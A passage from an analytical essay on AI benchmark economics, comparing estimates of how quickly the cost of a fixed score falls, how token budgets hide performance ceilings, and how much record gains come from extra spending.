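This approach has the advantage of accounting for token use and differences between testers. But dividing by the first cost makes each curve depend on which model was released first. OpenAI released o1-preview and the cheaper o1-mini on the same day. If o1-preview had come out a day earlier, the curve for a score of 35% would have begun with a steep drop, even though a one-day gap would not have mattered to buyers. One cheap release can also lower several curves at once, so the eleven curves contain much less information than eleven independent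 curves would. The approach also applies 2025 prices to older models, which may understate what the open-weight ones used to cost.

The cost of reaching a given score can fall even as the price per token rises. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens at high reasoning effort to score roughly 27%. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 reached the same score at low effort with about 5 million.

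The newer model used about a ninth of the tokens, but the total cost fell only about threefold, so each token must have cost around three times as much. Someone tracking only token prices would have concluded that the score had become more expensive. A threefold fall in eight months is equivalent to 5.2× a year. This is slow compared with WeirdML, perhaps because o4-mini was already one of the cheaper models of its time. Taking other evidence into account, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* puts the general trend at "very roughly" 5× to 10× a year.

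### Estimates from the second half of 2026

In September, Epoch AI published the more rigorous analysis promised in that February article. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) uses five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13× a year. The estimate covers a longer period than Gundlach and colleagues' data. It is a little higher than their result for AIME and about two and a half times their result for GPQA Diamond.

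*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the same work, describes this as four times faster than the fall in the price of DNA sequencing and six times faster than that of computing. In its main example, the cost fell much faster than the average. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for $0.0004 a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the decline at roughly 725-fold, which is nearly 100× a year. A forecast based on this example would have costs falling more than seven times as fast each year as one based on the average.

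Luna's price suggests that most of the saving came from generating fewer tokens. Kaliaperumal gives its launch price as $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. At that rate, $0.0004 buys at most 67 output tokens, even before paying for any input. If Roodman used the same prices, Luna must have answered with almost no reasoning, whereas o3 reasoned at length about each question.

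Two other estimates use the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a consultancy's blog post from August 2026, finds that a given score costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, measured the cost of running the whole index at several thresholds and found that it fell by a median factor of 73 a year.

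Ruiloba Portilla also tried a weighted average that gave more weight to trends with smaller statistical errors. The result was 32,000× a year, because of a single threshold, an index score of 20, whose trend included o1, an early reasoning model with expensive tokens and long answers. Without that threshold, the weighted average was 27× a year. Weighting by statistical error can distort the average when there are so few models, because a trend through a handful of points that happen to lie almost on a line has a tiny calculated error even if those points are unrepresentative.

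### Explaining the spread

The table gives all of these rates as annual reduction factors. Bracketed ranges are 90% intervals for the estimates from Gundlach and colleagues. For the other estimates, they show how the result changes with the choice of regression or weighting.

| Estimate | What it counts | Period | Annual reduction factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cottier and colleagues, six benchmarks | Price per token | 2021 to early 2025 | 9× to 900×, median 50× |
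| The same, GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond | Price per token | March 2023 to December 2024 | 40× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, GPQA Diamond | Whole run, Pareto models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5.3× (2.4× to 11.5×) |
| The same, AIME | Whole run, Pareto models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 11.7× (5.3× to 25.9×) |
| The same, SWE-bench Verified | Whole run, Pareto models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 4.7× (0.7× to 32×) |
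| The same, GPQA Diamond by score band | Whole run, cheapest models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 1.7× to 31× |
| Erol and colleagues, MATH-500 | Correct answer, with expert | May 2024 to February 2025 | 24.5× |
| The same, AIME 2024 | Correct answer, with expert | May 2024 to February 2025 | 3.2× |
| WeirdML | Cost per task | June 2023 to summer 2025 | 65× (33× to 146×) |
| Aider Polyglot | Cost of the exercises | About a year to summer 2025 | 365× (31× to 3,200×) |
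| Epoch AI, FrontierMath at 27% | Whole run, two models | April to December 2025 | About 5× |
| Roodman, five benchmarks | Cost of a given score | 2023 to 2026 | 13× |
| CatalystNeuro, Intelligence Index | Cost per task | Year to August 2026 | About 30× |
| Ruiloba Portilla, Intelligence Index | Whole run | Up to mid-2026 | Median 73× (27× to 32,000×) |

The unit of cost matters less than one might expect. Studies that count tokens appear at both ends of the table, and where Cottier and colleagues calculated both versions, the results differed by at most a factor of two. The unit matters more for individual comparisons, such as the one on FrontierMath, and will probably matter more in future because reasoning models vary so much in how many tokens they generate. The cost-of-pass results are a separate case because they include the price of a human expert.

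The calendar period doesn't explain much either, since Gundlach et al. and Cottier et al. both have data from 2024 and reach very different results. The length of the period matters more. Converting a few months' change into an annual rate raises it to a power, so a lucky release at the end of a short trend has a very large effect on that rate. The 900× trend covers seven months, while Roodman's 13× covers three years.

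Most of the remaining spread in the estimates seems to come from how high a score they track and when they start tracking it. Estimates that track a score from the day a model first reaches it are mostly high, such as Cottier and colleagues' median of 50× and WeirdML's 65×. Gundlach and colleagues' pooled regressions, which average over old and new scores, give about 5× to 12×. The o3 and Luna example fits this pattern, since 75% on GPQA Diamond was still expensive to reach when the comparison began.

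These rates can both be right for different questions. For a typical score over several years, the best-supported estimate is that the price falls by about 5× to 15× a year. For a score that only the most expensive models have just reached, a fall of 30× or more in the first year is plausible, followed by a slower decline. In Cottier and colleagues' data, the token price of GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond fell 75-fold in the first year and about fourfold in the next nine months. But the price of GPT-3's level on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only threefold in its first year, from $60 to $20, and then dropped to $2 by March 2023. A constant annual factor is a convenient summary, but where the price falls steeply at first, it underestimates the early decline and overestimates the later one.

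### Whether the cheaper model is as good

All these estimates assume that models with the same score are equally good. There are at least two reasons to doubt this, and both suggest the measured rates are too high.

The first problem is training aimed at the benchmark. Cottier and colleagues warn that developers may train on test questions by accident, or use what they know about a benchmark when choosing training data. They think the latter has become more common since 2024. Epoch AI's February article says their study is probably "unusually vulnerable" to this problem.

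Kaliaperumal describes a recent case at the top of the frontier in which Claude Opus 5 scored almost four times the previous record on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. On Witness, an independent puzzle benchmark, it was statistically tied with two other leading models. The difference is consistent with training on puzzles similar to ARC-AGI-3, but doesn't prove it.

Even slightly inflated scores can have a large effect on measured costs. In the GPQA Diamond regression above, a tenfold increase in cost is associated with a gain of 0.57 logits. Suppose that benchmark-specific training raises a new model's score from 60% to 65% without making it any more useful. Those five points equal 0.21 logits, a gain that would otherwise require 2.4 times the spending. A true annual cost reduction of 5× would therefore look like 12×. This error arises only if the inflation grows over time, because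 inflating every model's score by the same five points would cancel out. To keep distorting the annual rate by the same amount, the inflation would have to grow by another five points each year.

The second reason is distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger model's answers. This is one of the main ways to make a given score cheaper. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* observes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. It also suggests that below some size, a model may be too small for general work as an agent, however good the distillation. If so, the cost of a benchmark score could keep falling after the cost of dependable work has stopped.

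OpenAI's own results for Luna show how uneven a cheap model can be. Luna came out eleven weeks after GPT-5.5, the company's previous flagship, at a fifth of the price per token. Kaliaperumal counted 23 benchmarks with results for both models, and Luna scored higher on nine and lower on 14. It did better on seven of ten benchmarks of professional and agentic work, but on a test of recalling details from long documents it scored 41.3%, compared with 81.5% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's level of performance had arguably become much cheaper in eleven weeks for a company that uses AI for professional and agentic work, but not for a law firm that uses it to search long case files.

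## Measuring how fast the attainable score rises

The highest attainable score is harder to measure than the cost of reaching a fixed score, because showing directly that more spending wouldn't have helped requires spending more. Researchers have published many annual rates for falling costs but hardly any for rises in the highest attainable score. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that give several generations of models very large budgets, and from record benchmark scores, which are often reported without costs.

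### How a test can hide the ceiling

Readers of a published result usually can't tell whether a plateau reflects the model's limits or only a cap on tokens, turns or time. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources for the benchmarks they studied and found no token limit stated in 42.

A token cap lowers scores most on long tasks. *More compute, more capability*, a follow-up from the AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the fewest tokens any model needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. Across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking exercises, tokens grew roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens, so a fixed budget runs out on the longest tasks first. One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company's network that would take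 an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so every model would have failed it under a cap of 10 million.

Performance may never level off as agents use more tokens. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks, using between 100,000 and 100 million tokens. All of them kept improving, though each additional token eventually helped less. Ruiloba Portilla, however, found that performance levelled off at some token count in every release period. The scoring scale may explain part of the disagreement, because *When Agents Slow Down* uses Elo ratings, which rank solutions by how often they beat one another and have no maximum.

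Another way to look for a ceiling is to repeat the test many times and count the problems a model solves at least once. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) did this with 32 runs of GPT-5:

| Runs | Problems solved at least once | Gain from the last doubling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 29% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 points |
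| 16 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 points |

Each doubling of the number of attempts added about one percentage point less than the one before, which suggests a limit below 50%. As a check, Epoch AI gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems it had never solved, and GPT-5 solved none of them. Across all the model runs Epoch AI had on file, 57% of the problems had been solved at least once, and Epoch AI guessed that more runs would not raise that share to 70%.

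Such an estimate applies only to the tools the models had. ChatGPT Agent, the only system with web search, solved 14 problems that no other system solved. The estimate also depends on the answer key. Epoch AI allowed for faults in up to 10% of the problems, but in June 2026 its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* addressed errors in 42% of them. A model gets no credit for a correct answer that doesn't match a faulty key, so the apparent ceiling of 2025 was probably too low.

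### The AI Security Institute's experiment

The most careful study of ceilings so far is by McFadyen and colleagues. Its main experiment tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three from Anthropic's Opus line and three from OpenAI's GPT-5 line. It used five benchmarks: TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software), FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. Budgets ranged from 5 to 30 million tokens per run. The study also included existing results from The Last Ones, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens, and from 71 hacking exercises, with 50 million. In total it covered 12 models and seven benchmarks, though only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were tested on all seven.

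Each model had five runs on every task under each of two conditions. In one, it learned after each submission whether the answer was right, and in the other, it learned only that the answer had been saved. The hacking tests used only the condition with feedback. A model could submit up to 999 times. When its working text grew too long, it wrote a summary and continued from that. To avoid paying for repetition, the researchers stopped a run when a separate model judged that three or more submissions in a row were equivalent.

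They then compared the scores at these budgets with the scores at the budgets that testers usually allow:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
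| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column, which is not in the paper, adjusts for how much each budget was raised. After this adjustment, the score on TerminalBench rose almost as steeply as on FrontierMath. McFadyen and colleagues describe both software benchmarks as having little headroom, but they raised the TerminalBench budget by only 37%. The usual TerminalBench budget of 7.3 million tokens is also the top of a range, corresponding to a time limit of 3.3 hours when the median limit is 15 minutes. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the software benchmarks by about 25%.

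The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam also varied widely, with a spread between models nearly as large as the average gain.

Under the study's plateau rule, described earlier, a curve is flat if its slope is below one point per tenfold increase in tokens, which means a gain of less than 0.3 points over the last doubling of the budget. On a benchmark of 100 tasks with right-or-wrong marking, each condition has 500 runs, worth 0.2 points each. A curve meets this strict standard only if at most one of the 500 runs found its first right answer in the second half of the budget. On FrontierMath, where the study used only 12 problems, a single lucky late success in 60 runs can make a flat curve count as rising, because it gives a slope of 5.5 points per tenfold increase.

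By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores flattened early, while most of the later models kept improving. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had stalled at a low score, and Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, was already completing most of the steps.

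A curve can flatten even when most runs stop before using their whole token budget. On FrontierMath without feedback, 94% of runs ended because the model kept repeating an answer, and 6% ran out of tokens. A different way of using the tokens might still have raised the score.

As an alternative, McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten separate runs and counted a task as solved if any run solved it. The average score rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath. On HealthBench, where they counted any answer above the median as a success, it rose from 50% to 78%. HealthBench had the clearest plateau, but a user who can recognise the best of ten answers could score well above it.

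### Reach, efficiency and reliability

A newer model can score higher because it solves tasks that older models couldn't, because it needs fewer tokens for the same tasks, or because it fails less often on tasks within its ability. McFadyen and colleagues measured each of these separately:

- **Reach** is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs. Requiring two successes rules out a single lucky run.
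- **Efficiency** is the number of output tokens a model needs to solve the tasks within its reach.
- **Reliability** is the share of runs that succeed on those tasks.

For each benchmark and each measure, they fitted a regression of the form

outcome = α + β_gen·g + β_ease·e + β_int·g·e

The variable g is the model's release date, scaled so that the oldest and newest models are one unit apart, and e is how easy the task is, judged by how often models solve it. The coefficient β_gen is therefore the fitted change from the oldest model to the newest on a task of average difficulty. The oldest and newest models are a year apart for the hacking exercises and ten months apart for the other benchmarks. The Last Ones is missing because it is a single task.

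| Benchmark | Reach | Efficiency | Efficiency, shared tasks only | Reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking exercises | +0.488 | −0.599 (4.0× fewer tokens) | −0.396 (2.5×) | +0.218 |
| TerminalBench | +0.248 | −0.174 (1.5×) | −0.215 (1.6×) | +0.146 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +0.035 | −0.092 (1.2×) | −0.106 (1.3×) | +0.102 |
| FrontierMath | +0.631 | −0.165* | too few tasks | +0.605 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +0.188 | +0.030* | −0.030* | +0.223 |
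| HealthBench | +0.097 | −0.294 (2.0×) | −0.204 (1.6×) | +0.009* |

An asterisk marks a result statistically indistinguishable from zero. Reach and reliability are shares, so +0.488 means 49 percentage points. Efficiency uses base-10 logarithms, so −0.599 means token use fell by a factor of 10^0.599, or 4.0.

Reach rose on all six benchmarks, reliability on five and efficiency on four. On the hacking exercises, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, reach rose significantly more for harder tasks. The FrontierMath figures are the largest but also the least certain, because they come from 12 public problems that newer models may have seen in training.

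The efficiency figures have a selection problem, because token use is defined only for tasks that a model solves. Suppose an old model solves ten easy tasks with 100,000 tokens each. A new model solves the same ten with 50,000 each, plus ten hard ones with 500,000 each. Its average is 275,000, so it looks less efficient even though it uses half as many tokens on every task that both models solve. The regression reduces this distortion by giving each task its own baseline, but may not remove it.

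As a check, McFadyen and colleagues repeated the analysis using only tasks that every model had solved. This left 27 of the 71 hacking exercises and 71 of the 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, but only four FrontierMath problems, too few for an estimate. Any large efficiency gains hidden by selection should have appeared in this subset, but the gains grew only slightly on the two software benchmarks and shrank on the hacking exercises and HealthBench.

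The smaller gain on the hacking exercises makes sense if newer models save more on hard tasks, since the shared tasks are the easy ones. The interaction coefficient for those exercises, +0.766, implies the same thing. (The paper's appendix interprets the sign the other way round, but in the equation it prints, a positive value means smaller savings on easier tasks.)

The three measures overlap. A model that solves a task in 10% of its runs has an 8% chance of succeeding at least twice in five runs, while one that solves it in 30% of its runs has a 47% chance. Some of the increase in reach may therefore come from better reliability on tasks that older models could already solve occasionally.

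Gains in reach are also hard to separate from gains in efficiency where the curves are still rising. On the hacking exercises, the newest model needed 2.5 to 4 times fewer tokens than the oldest, so it could do with 50 million tokens about what the oldest would have needed 125 to 200 million to do. The oldest model was still improving at 50 million, and nobody knows how many of the "new" tasks it would have solved with 200 million. Some of the apparent rise in the attainable score could therefore be a gain in efficiency. This is less of a concern on FrontierMath, where the oldest models had levelled off.

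The study also measures tokens rather than dollars, so it misses any fall in the price of a token. It includes no small, cheap models, which set many of the price records in the previous section. Its finding that newer models gained more from reach and reliability than from efficiency is therefore compatible with the cost of a fixed score falling 5× to 15× a year.

### How the test budget changes the trend

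If newer models make better use of large budgets, a test with a small budget understates them more than it understates their predecessors, and progress looks slower than it is. Here is an invented example with two models released a year apart:

| Budget (tokens) | Older model | Newer model | Rise in logits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 30% | 40% | 0.44 |
| 10 million | 36% | 60% | 0.98 |
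| 100 million | 36% | 72% | 1.52 |

The trend is more than three times as steep at 100 million tokens as at 1 million. The 1.52 logits is a lower bound on the rise in the ceiling, because the newer model's score hasn't levelled off.

AISI found a similar effect in its hacking exercises. It measures a model's 80% time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks the model has an 80% chance of completing. For the best current models, this was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon at 2.5 million tokens doubled every 4.7 months, or about sixfold growth a year. A trend 60% steeper than that would mean doubling every 2.9 months, or about 17-fold growth a year.

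In an earlier post, AISI dates the change in hacking tests to about November 2025. Models since then have benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers normally allow.

The effect varies by benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues measured how steeply each model's score rose once the model began solving tasks. On the hacking exercises, newer models almost always had steeper curves. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, the newer model had the steeper curve in 12 of the 15 pairs. This is suggestive, but a random ordering of six models would produce at least 12 such pairs about 7% of the time. On the other three benchmarks, the newer model had the steeper curve in close to half the pairs.

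The measured gap between model generations also depends on how testers use a large budget. Dividing it among ten separate runs narrows the gap. This approach helped older models more than newer ones on all five benchmarks in the main experiment, partly because newer models already solve more tasks on the first attempt and have less left to gain. Long single runs tend to widen the gap.

### Estimating a trend in the ceiling

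Estimating how fast the ceiling rises would take a fixed set of tasks and several generations of models, all with the same tools, feedback and range of budgets. For each release date, one would take the best score that any model so far had reached at the largest budget, convert it to a logit and fit a line:

logit c = α + γ·t

Here c is the ceiling and γ is the number of logits it gains each year. If a curve was still rising at the largest budget, the analyst would treat the score there as a lower bound on c. Repeating the fit at smaller budgets would show how much γ depends on the budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations over a wide, shared range of budgets. In a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown also argues for curves instead of single scores. Nobody seems to have run such a comparison over enough generations to estimate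 γ reliably.

*EdgeBench* (2026) gave each model two hours on the same 18 tasks and fitted a trend to the top two models at each release date. On that trend, the improvement a model achieved within the two hours doubled about every three months. The estimated rate depends on the choice of endpoints. From GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the improvement rose about eightfold in 221 days, doubling every two and a half months. The equal time limit makes the comparison fair, but two hours is short, and the trend measures the score at a fixed budget rather than the highest attainable score.

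Recording costs alongside top scores would help separate the two movements. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, did so in October. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems for $36. ProofCouncil, a system that organises Astra's work and uses far more computation, solved nine for $1,888. In the previous round, ProofCouncil had solved seven for $3,200. The best of these scores rose from seven to nine, while the cost of solving seven fell almost 90-fold. But each round uses new problems, which could easily account for a difference of two in ten.

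Saturated benchmarks also make progress hard to measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark. The FrontierMath tier has 43 problems, so a score of 98% means missing about one, and a later model can gain only that one problem. A trend fitted to these scores would level off even if models kept improving. Dropping the saturated scores would bias the sample by removing the strongest models.

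Testers can switch to a harder benchmark, but models often score near zero on new ones. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) tested five models on 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. The test cannot rank those four, and a score of zero has no finite logit.

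Epoch AI instead combines many benchmarks into one index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports index scores of 166 for Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. An index can keep rising after individual tests saturate, which matters for forecasting risk, but a single score per model doesn't show how performance changes with spending.

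### How forecasts of top scores have fared

Recent forecasts of top scores have mostly been too low. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have strong records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

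Todd's forecasts, made for a panel he joined in August 2025, were higher than most. He expected the best FrontierMath score to be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The record was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but models had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. He did better on the 80% time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Most forecasters expected it to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but models passed that in April. Todd forecast six hours, which seems on track.

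The FrontierMath forecast of 32% was low even given what was known at the time. By October 2025, Epoch AI had already recorded a score of 29% in a single run, so the forecast implied almost no progress over the next 14 months. Todd gives two reasons for the error. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and he set his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Second, he thought in percentage points, but at low scores a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20% (0.71 and 0.81 on the logit scale).

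The forecasters were wrong because they expected the trend to slow, not because extrapolation itself failed. In the same October article, Epoch AI gave its own projection that the FrontierMath score would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. A straight line in logits from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September passes 70% in April, so the projection was probably about right. But this is only one success, in a period when the faster trend happened to hold. Epoch AI also corrected the faulty problems in June, so some of the later rise may come from answers that the old key would have marked wrong.

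None of these forecasts specified a budget. When Epoch AI raised its limit from 100,000 to 1 million tokens per problem, GPT-5's score went from 25% to 29%, though it had exceeded the old limit on only 3% of problems. A record score can therefore rise because testers allow more spending or because models improve, and a forecast of the record covers both.

Todd also expected AI to do much worse on problems that nobody has solved than on difficult problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by December 2027. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for such a result was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, although formal validation could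 take several years. Yet Astra's score of 3% on the Erdős problems suggests that a gap remains at $300 per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom also note that AI developers often don't disclose what their mathematical successes cost or how many attempts failed.

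## How much progress comes from spending more

A record score can rise because the frontier has shifted or because someone has moved along it to a larger budget. Take the first invented frontier from earlier, where logit s = 0.7t + 0.6·ln x. A dollar buys a score of 50% today and 67% in a year. If the developers chasing the record spend $3 per task next year instead of $1, the record will be 80%. It will have gained 1.36 logits, of which 0.70 come from the shift and 0.66 from the tripled budget. In general,

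yearly gain in the record = g + b·k

where k is the yearly growth in ln x, the logarithm of spending. A buyer whose budget stays the same gets only g. Anyone who extrapolates the record assumes that b·k will continue too, and budgets can't triple every year indefinitely.

### The same trend with and without cost

To separate the two parts, Gundlach and colleagues fitted a pair of regressions to the same models:

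logit(score) = α + β·t

logit(score) = α′ + β′·t + β_p·log(cost)

β is the observed yearly gain, and β′ is the yearly gain among models that cost the same to run. The difference is the part of the gain associated with rising cost. For Pareto models on GPQA Diamond, controlling for cost lowers the yearly gain from 1.30 logits to 0.68, so about half of the apparent progress is associated with higher spending. Date alone explains 41% of the variation in scores, and adding cost raises this to 88%.

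The other two benchmarks look quite different. The last two columns here are calculated from the paper's coefficients:

| Benchmark (Pareto models) | Observed gain per year | Gain at constant cost | Share that goes with cost | Implied yearly growth in cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond | 1.30 | 0.68 | 48% | 12× |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.10 | 0.89 | 19% | 1.9× |
| AIME | 2.60 | 2.20 | 15% | 1.8× |

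Because both regressions are least-squares fits to the same data, the gap between β and β′ equals β_p times the yearly growth in log(cost). On GPQA Diamond, the gap is 0.62 and β_p is 0.57, which implies that log(cost) grew by 1.09 a year. The logarithm is base 10, so spending grew about 12× a year.

Gundlach and colleagues' headline comparison is a different one. They compare the trend among record-setting models, with no adjustment for cost, to the cost-adjusted trend among Pareto models. The records rise 48% faster on GPQA Diamond, 12% faster on SWE-bench Verified and 14% faster on AIME. (The two figures of 48% for GPQA Diamond agree by coincidence. A trend that is 48% faster owes about a third of its speed to the difference, not half.)

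This comparison changes both the sample and the adjustment at once. The record-setting samples are also small, with seven models on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the others. When Gundlach and colleagues adjust for cost within these samples, the GPQA Diamond trend stays at 1.00 logits a year. The AIME trend rises from 2.50 to 3.30, but its cost coefficient is negative, which would mean that spending more lowers the score. Estimating three coefficients from five models gives very weak evidence. The Pareto regressions are better evidence, at least for GPQA Diamond (53 data points) and AIME (42). The SWE-bench Verified regression has only 13, and its observed gain of 1.10 has a standard error of 0.57.

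Even the better regressions don't show what extra spending alone would have achieved. The cost coefficient comes from comparing different models, and an expensive model may be larger, reason for longer or carry a higher margin. Older models may also have been unable to benefit from a bigger budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that the two oldest models in their FrontierMath test levelled off early, while most of the later ones kept improving. If the same holds on GPQA Diamond, giving last year's models this year's budget would have raised their scores by less than 0.62 logits. Part of the gain the regression attributes to spending would then be due to better models, which made the extra spending useful.

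### Why reversing the regression changes the answer

This GPQA Diamond fit implies that the cost of a fixed score fell about 16× a year, while regressing cost on score gives 5.3×. In both fits, Pareto models on average gained 1.30 logits a year and became 12 times as expensive, but the fits give different costs for an extra logit at any one date.

In the regression that predicts score from cost and date, a tenfold increase in cost is associated with a gain of 0.57 logits, so a one-logit gain corresponds to a 10^(1/0.57), or 57-fold, increase in cost. The reversed regression, which predicts cost from score and date, gives a smaller figure. Date alone explains 41% of the variation in score, and adding cost raises this to 88%, so cost explains (0.88 − 0.41)/(1 − 0.41), or 80%, of the variation that date leaves unexplained. This share equals the product of the two regressions' slopes, so the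 reversed slope is 0.80/0.57, or 1.40, and a one-logit gain corresponds to a 10^1.40, or 25-fold, increase in cost.

At the first rate, last year's models would have needed about 190 times the spending to match the actual gain of 1.30 logits, and at the second, about 66 times. The new models cost only 12 times as much, so a fixed score became 16 times cheaper at the first rate and 5.4 times cheaper at the second. The 5.4 figure matches the published 5.3× apart from rounding.

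The slopes differ because noise in the data biases the two regressions in opposite directions, so the true cost of a logit probably lies between the two figures. If every model lay exactly on the fitted surface, the two slopes would be equal.

The choice of slope affects the split between frontier shift and spending much less than it affects the annual cost reduction factor, which is ten raised to a power that depends on the slope. With the reversed slope, spending accounts for 60% of the yearly gain on GPQA Diamond instead of 48%.

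### Progress under a price cap

A simpler method, which needs no regression, is to cap the price and track the best score under the cap. When Gundlach and colleagues did this for GPQA Diamond, progress was slower under tighter caps, and they describe the capped scores as having reached a plateau. Only the best score with no price cap kept rising at its earlier rate. Their data end in November 2025, but GPT-5.6 Luna scored about 75% at $0.0004 a question in July 2026, which suggests that cheap models have improved since then.

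The cap made little difference on AIME and SWE-bench Verified. At one point on AIME, models costing $0.10 per run matched the accuracy that models costing $1.00 had reached three months earlier. At the average rates from the two regressions, that tenfold fall in cost would take 8 to 11 months.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that AIME and SWE-bench Verified gained more from reinforcement learning, which doesn't directly raise the cost of running a model. This explanation is only partly convincing, because reinforcement learning also teaches models to reason at greater length, which costs more. It would be easier to judge if they had separated the price per token from the number of tokens used in each trend.

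### Records cost more while fixed scores cost less

Over the same period, the cost of running the record-setting model rose between 3× and 18× a year, depending on the benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues give an example of how this can happen while prices fall. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement requires a hundred times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

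Their GPQA Diamond results allow the same calculation with real numbers. The record rose by 1.00 logits a year. In the first regression, a score one logit higher costs 57 times as much at a fixed date, and a year of progress makes any given score 16 times cheaper, so the record should become about 3.6 times as expensive each year. In the reversed regression, the corresponding factors are 25 and 5.4, so the record should become about 4.7 times as expensive. The two fits differ threefold on how fast a fixed score gets cheaper, but they give similar estimates of how fast records get more expensive. The cost of the record rises whenever the record gains more logits in a year than the score at a constant budget does. In the first regression, those gains are 1.00 and 0.68 logits.

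The actual increase on GPQA Diamond was probably steeper than either figure. The coefficients for the record-setting samples imply growth of about 3× a year on AIME and 6× on SWE-bench Verified, so the 18× probably comes from GPQA Diamond. A frontier that flattens near the top would explain this, since the last few points of accuracy cost more than a straight line in logits predicts.

Rising spending has also made some models expensive to evaluate. Gundlach and colleagues found that the average cost of running SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly constant, although some models now cost thousands of dollars to test. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran an early version of o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles at high effort. The highest scores are therefore the first results that a tester with a fixed budget can no longer afford to measure, and that tester may see slower progress than one who can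 pay for every test.

### The hourly cost of agents

An exam such as GPQA Diamond keeps the same questions, so a higher total cost means more spending per question. Rising costs are harder to interpret for agents, because newer agents also attempt longer tasks. METR's 50% time horizon is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that a model completes half the time. If the horizon and the cost of a task of that length both triple in a year, an agent still costs the same fraction of a human wage. If the cost grows faster than the horizon, each record horizon costs more relative to human wages than the previous one.

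In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord looked for evidence of this in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* He defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its 50% horizon divided by the length of that horizon in human hours. He had asked METR for its total spending on each model, but METR pointed out that it runs models well after their performance levels off, sometimes using many times the necessary budget. Ord therefore used a METR chart that plots each model's horizon against the budget per task.

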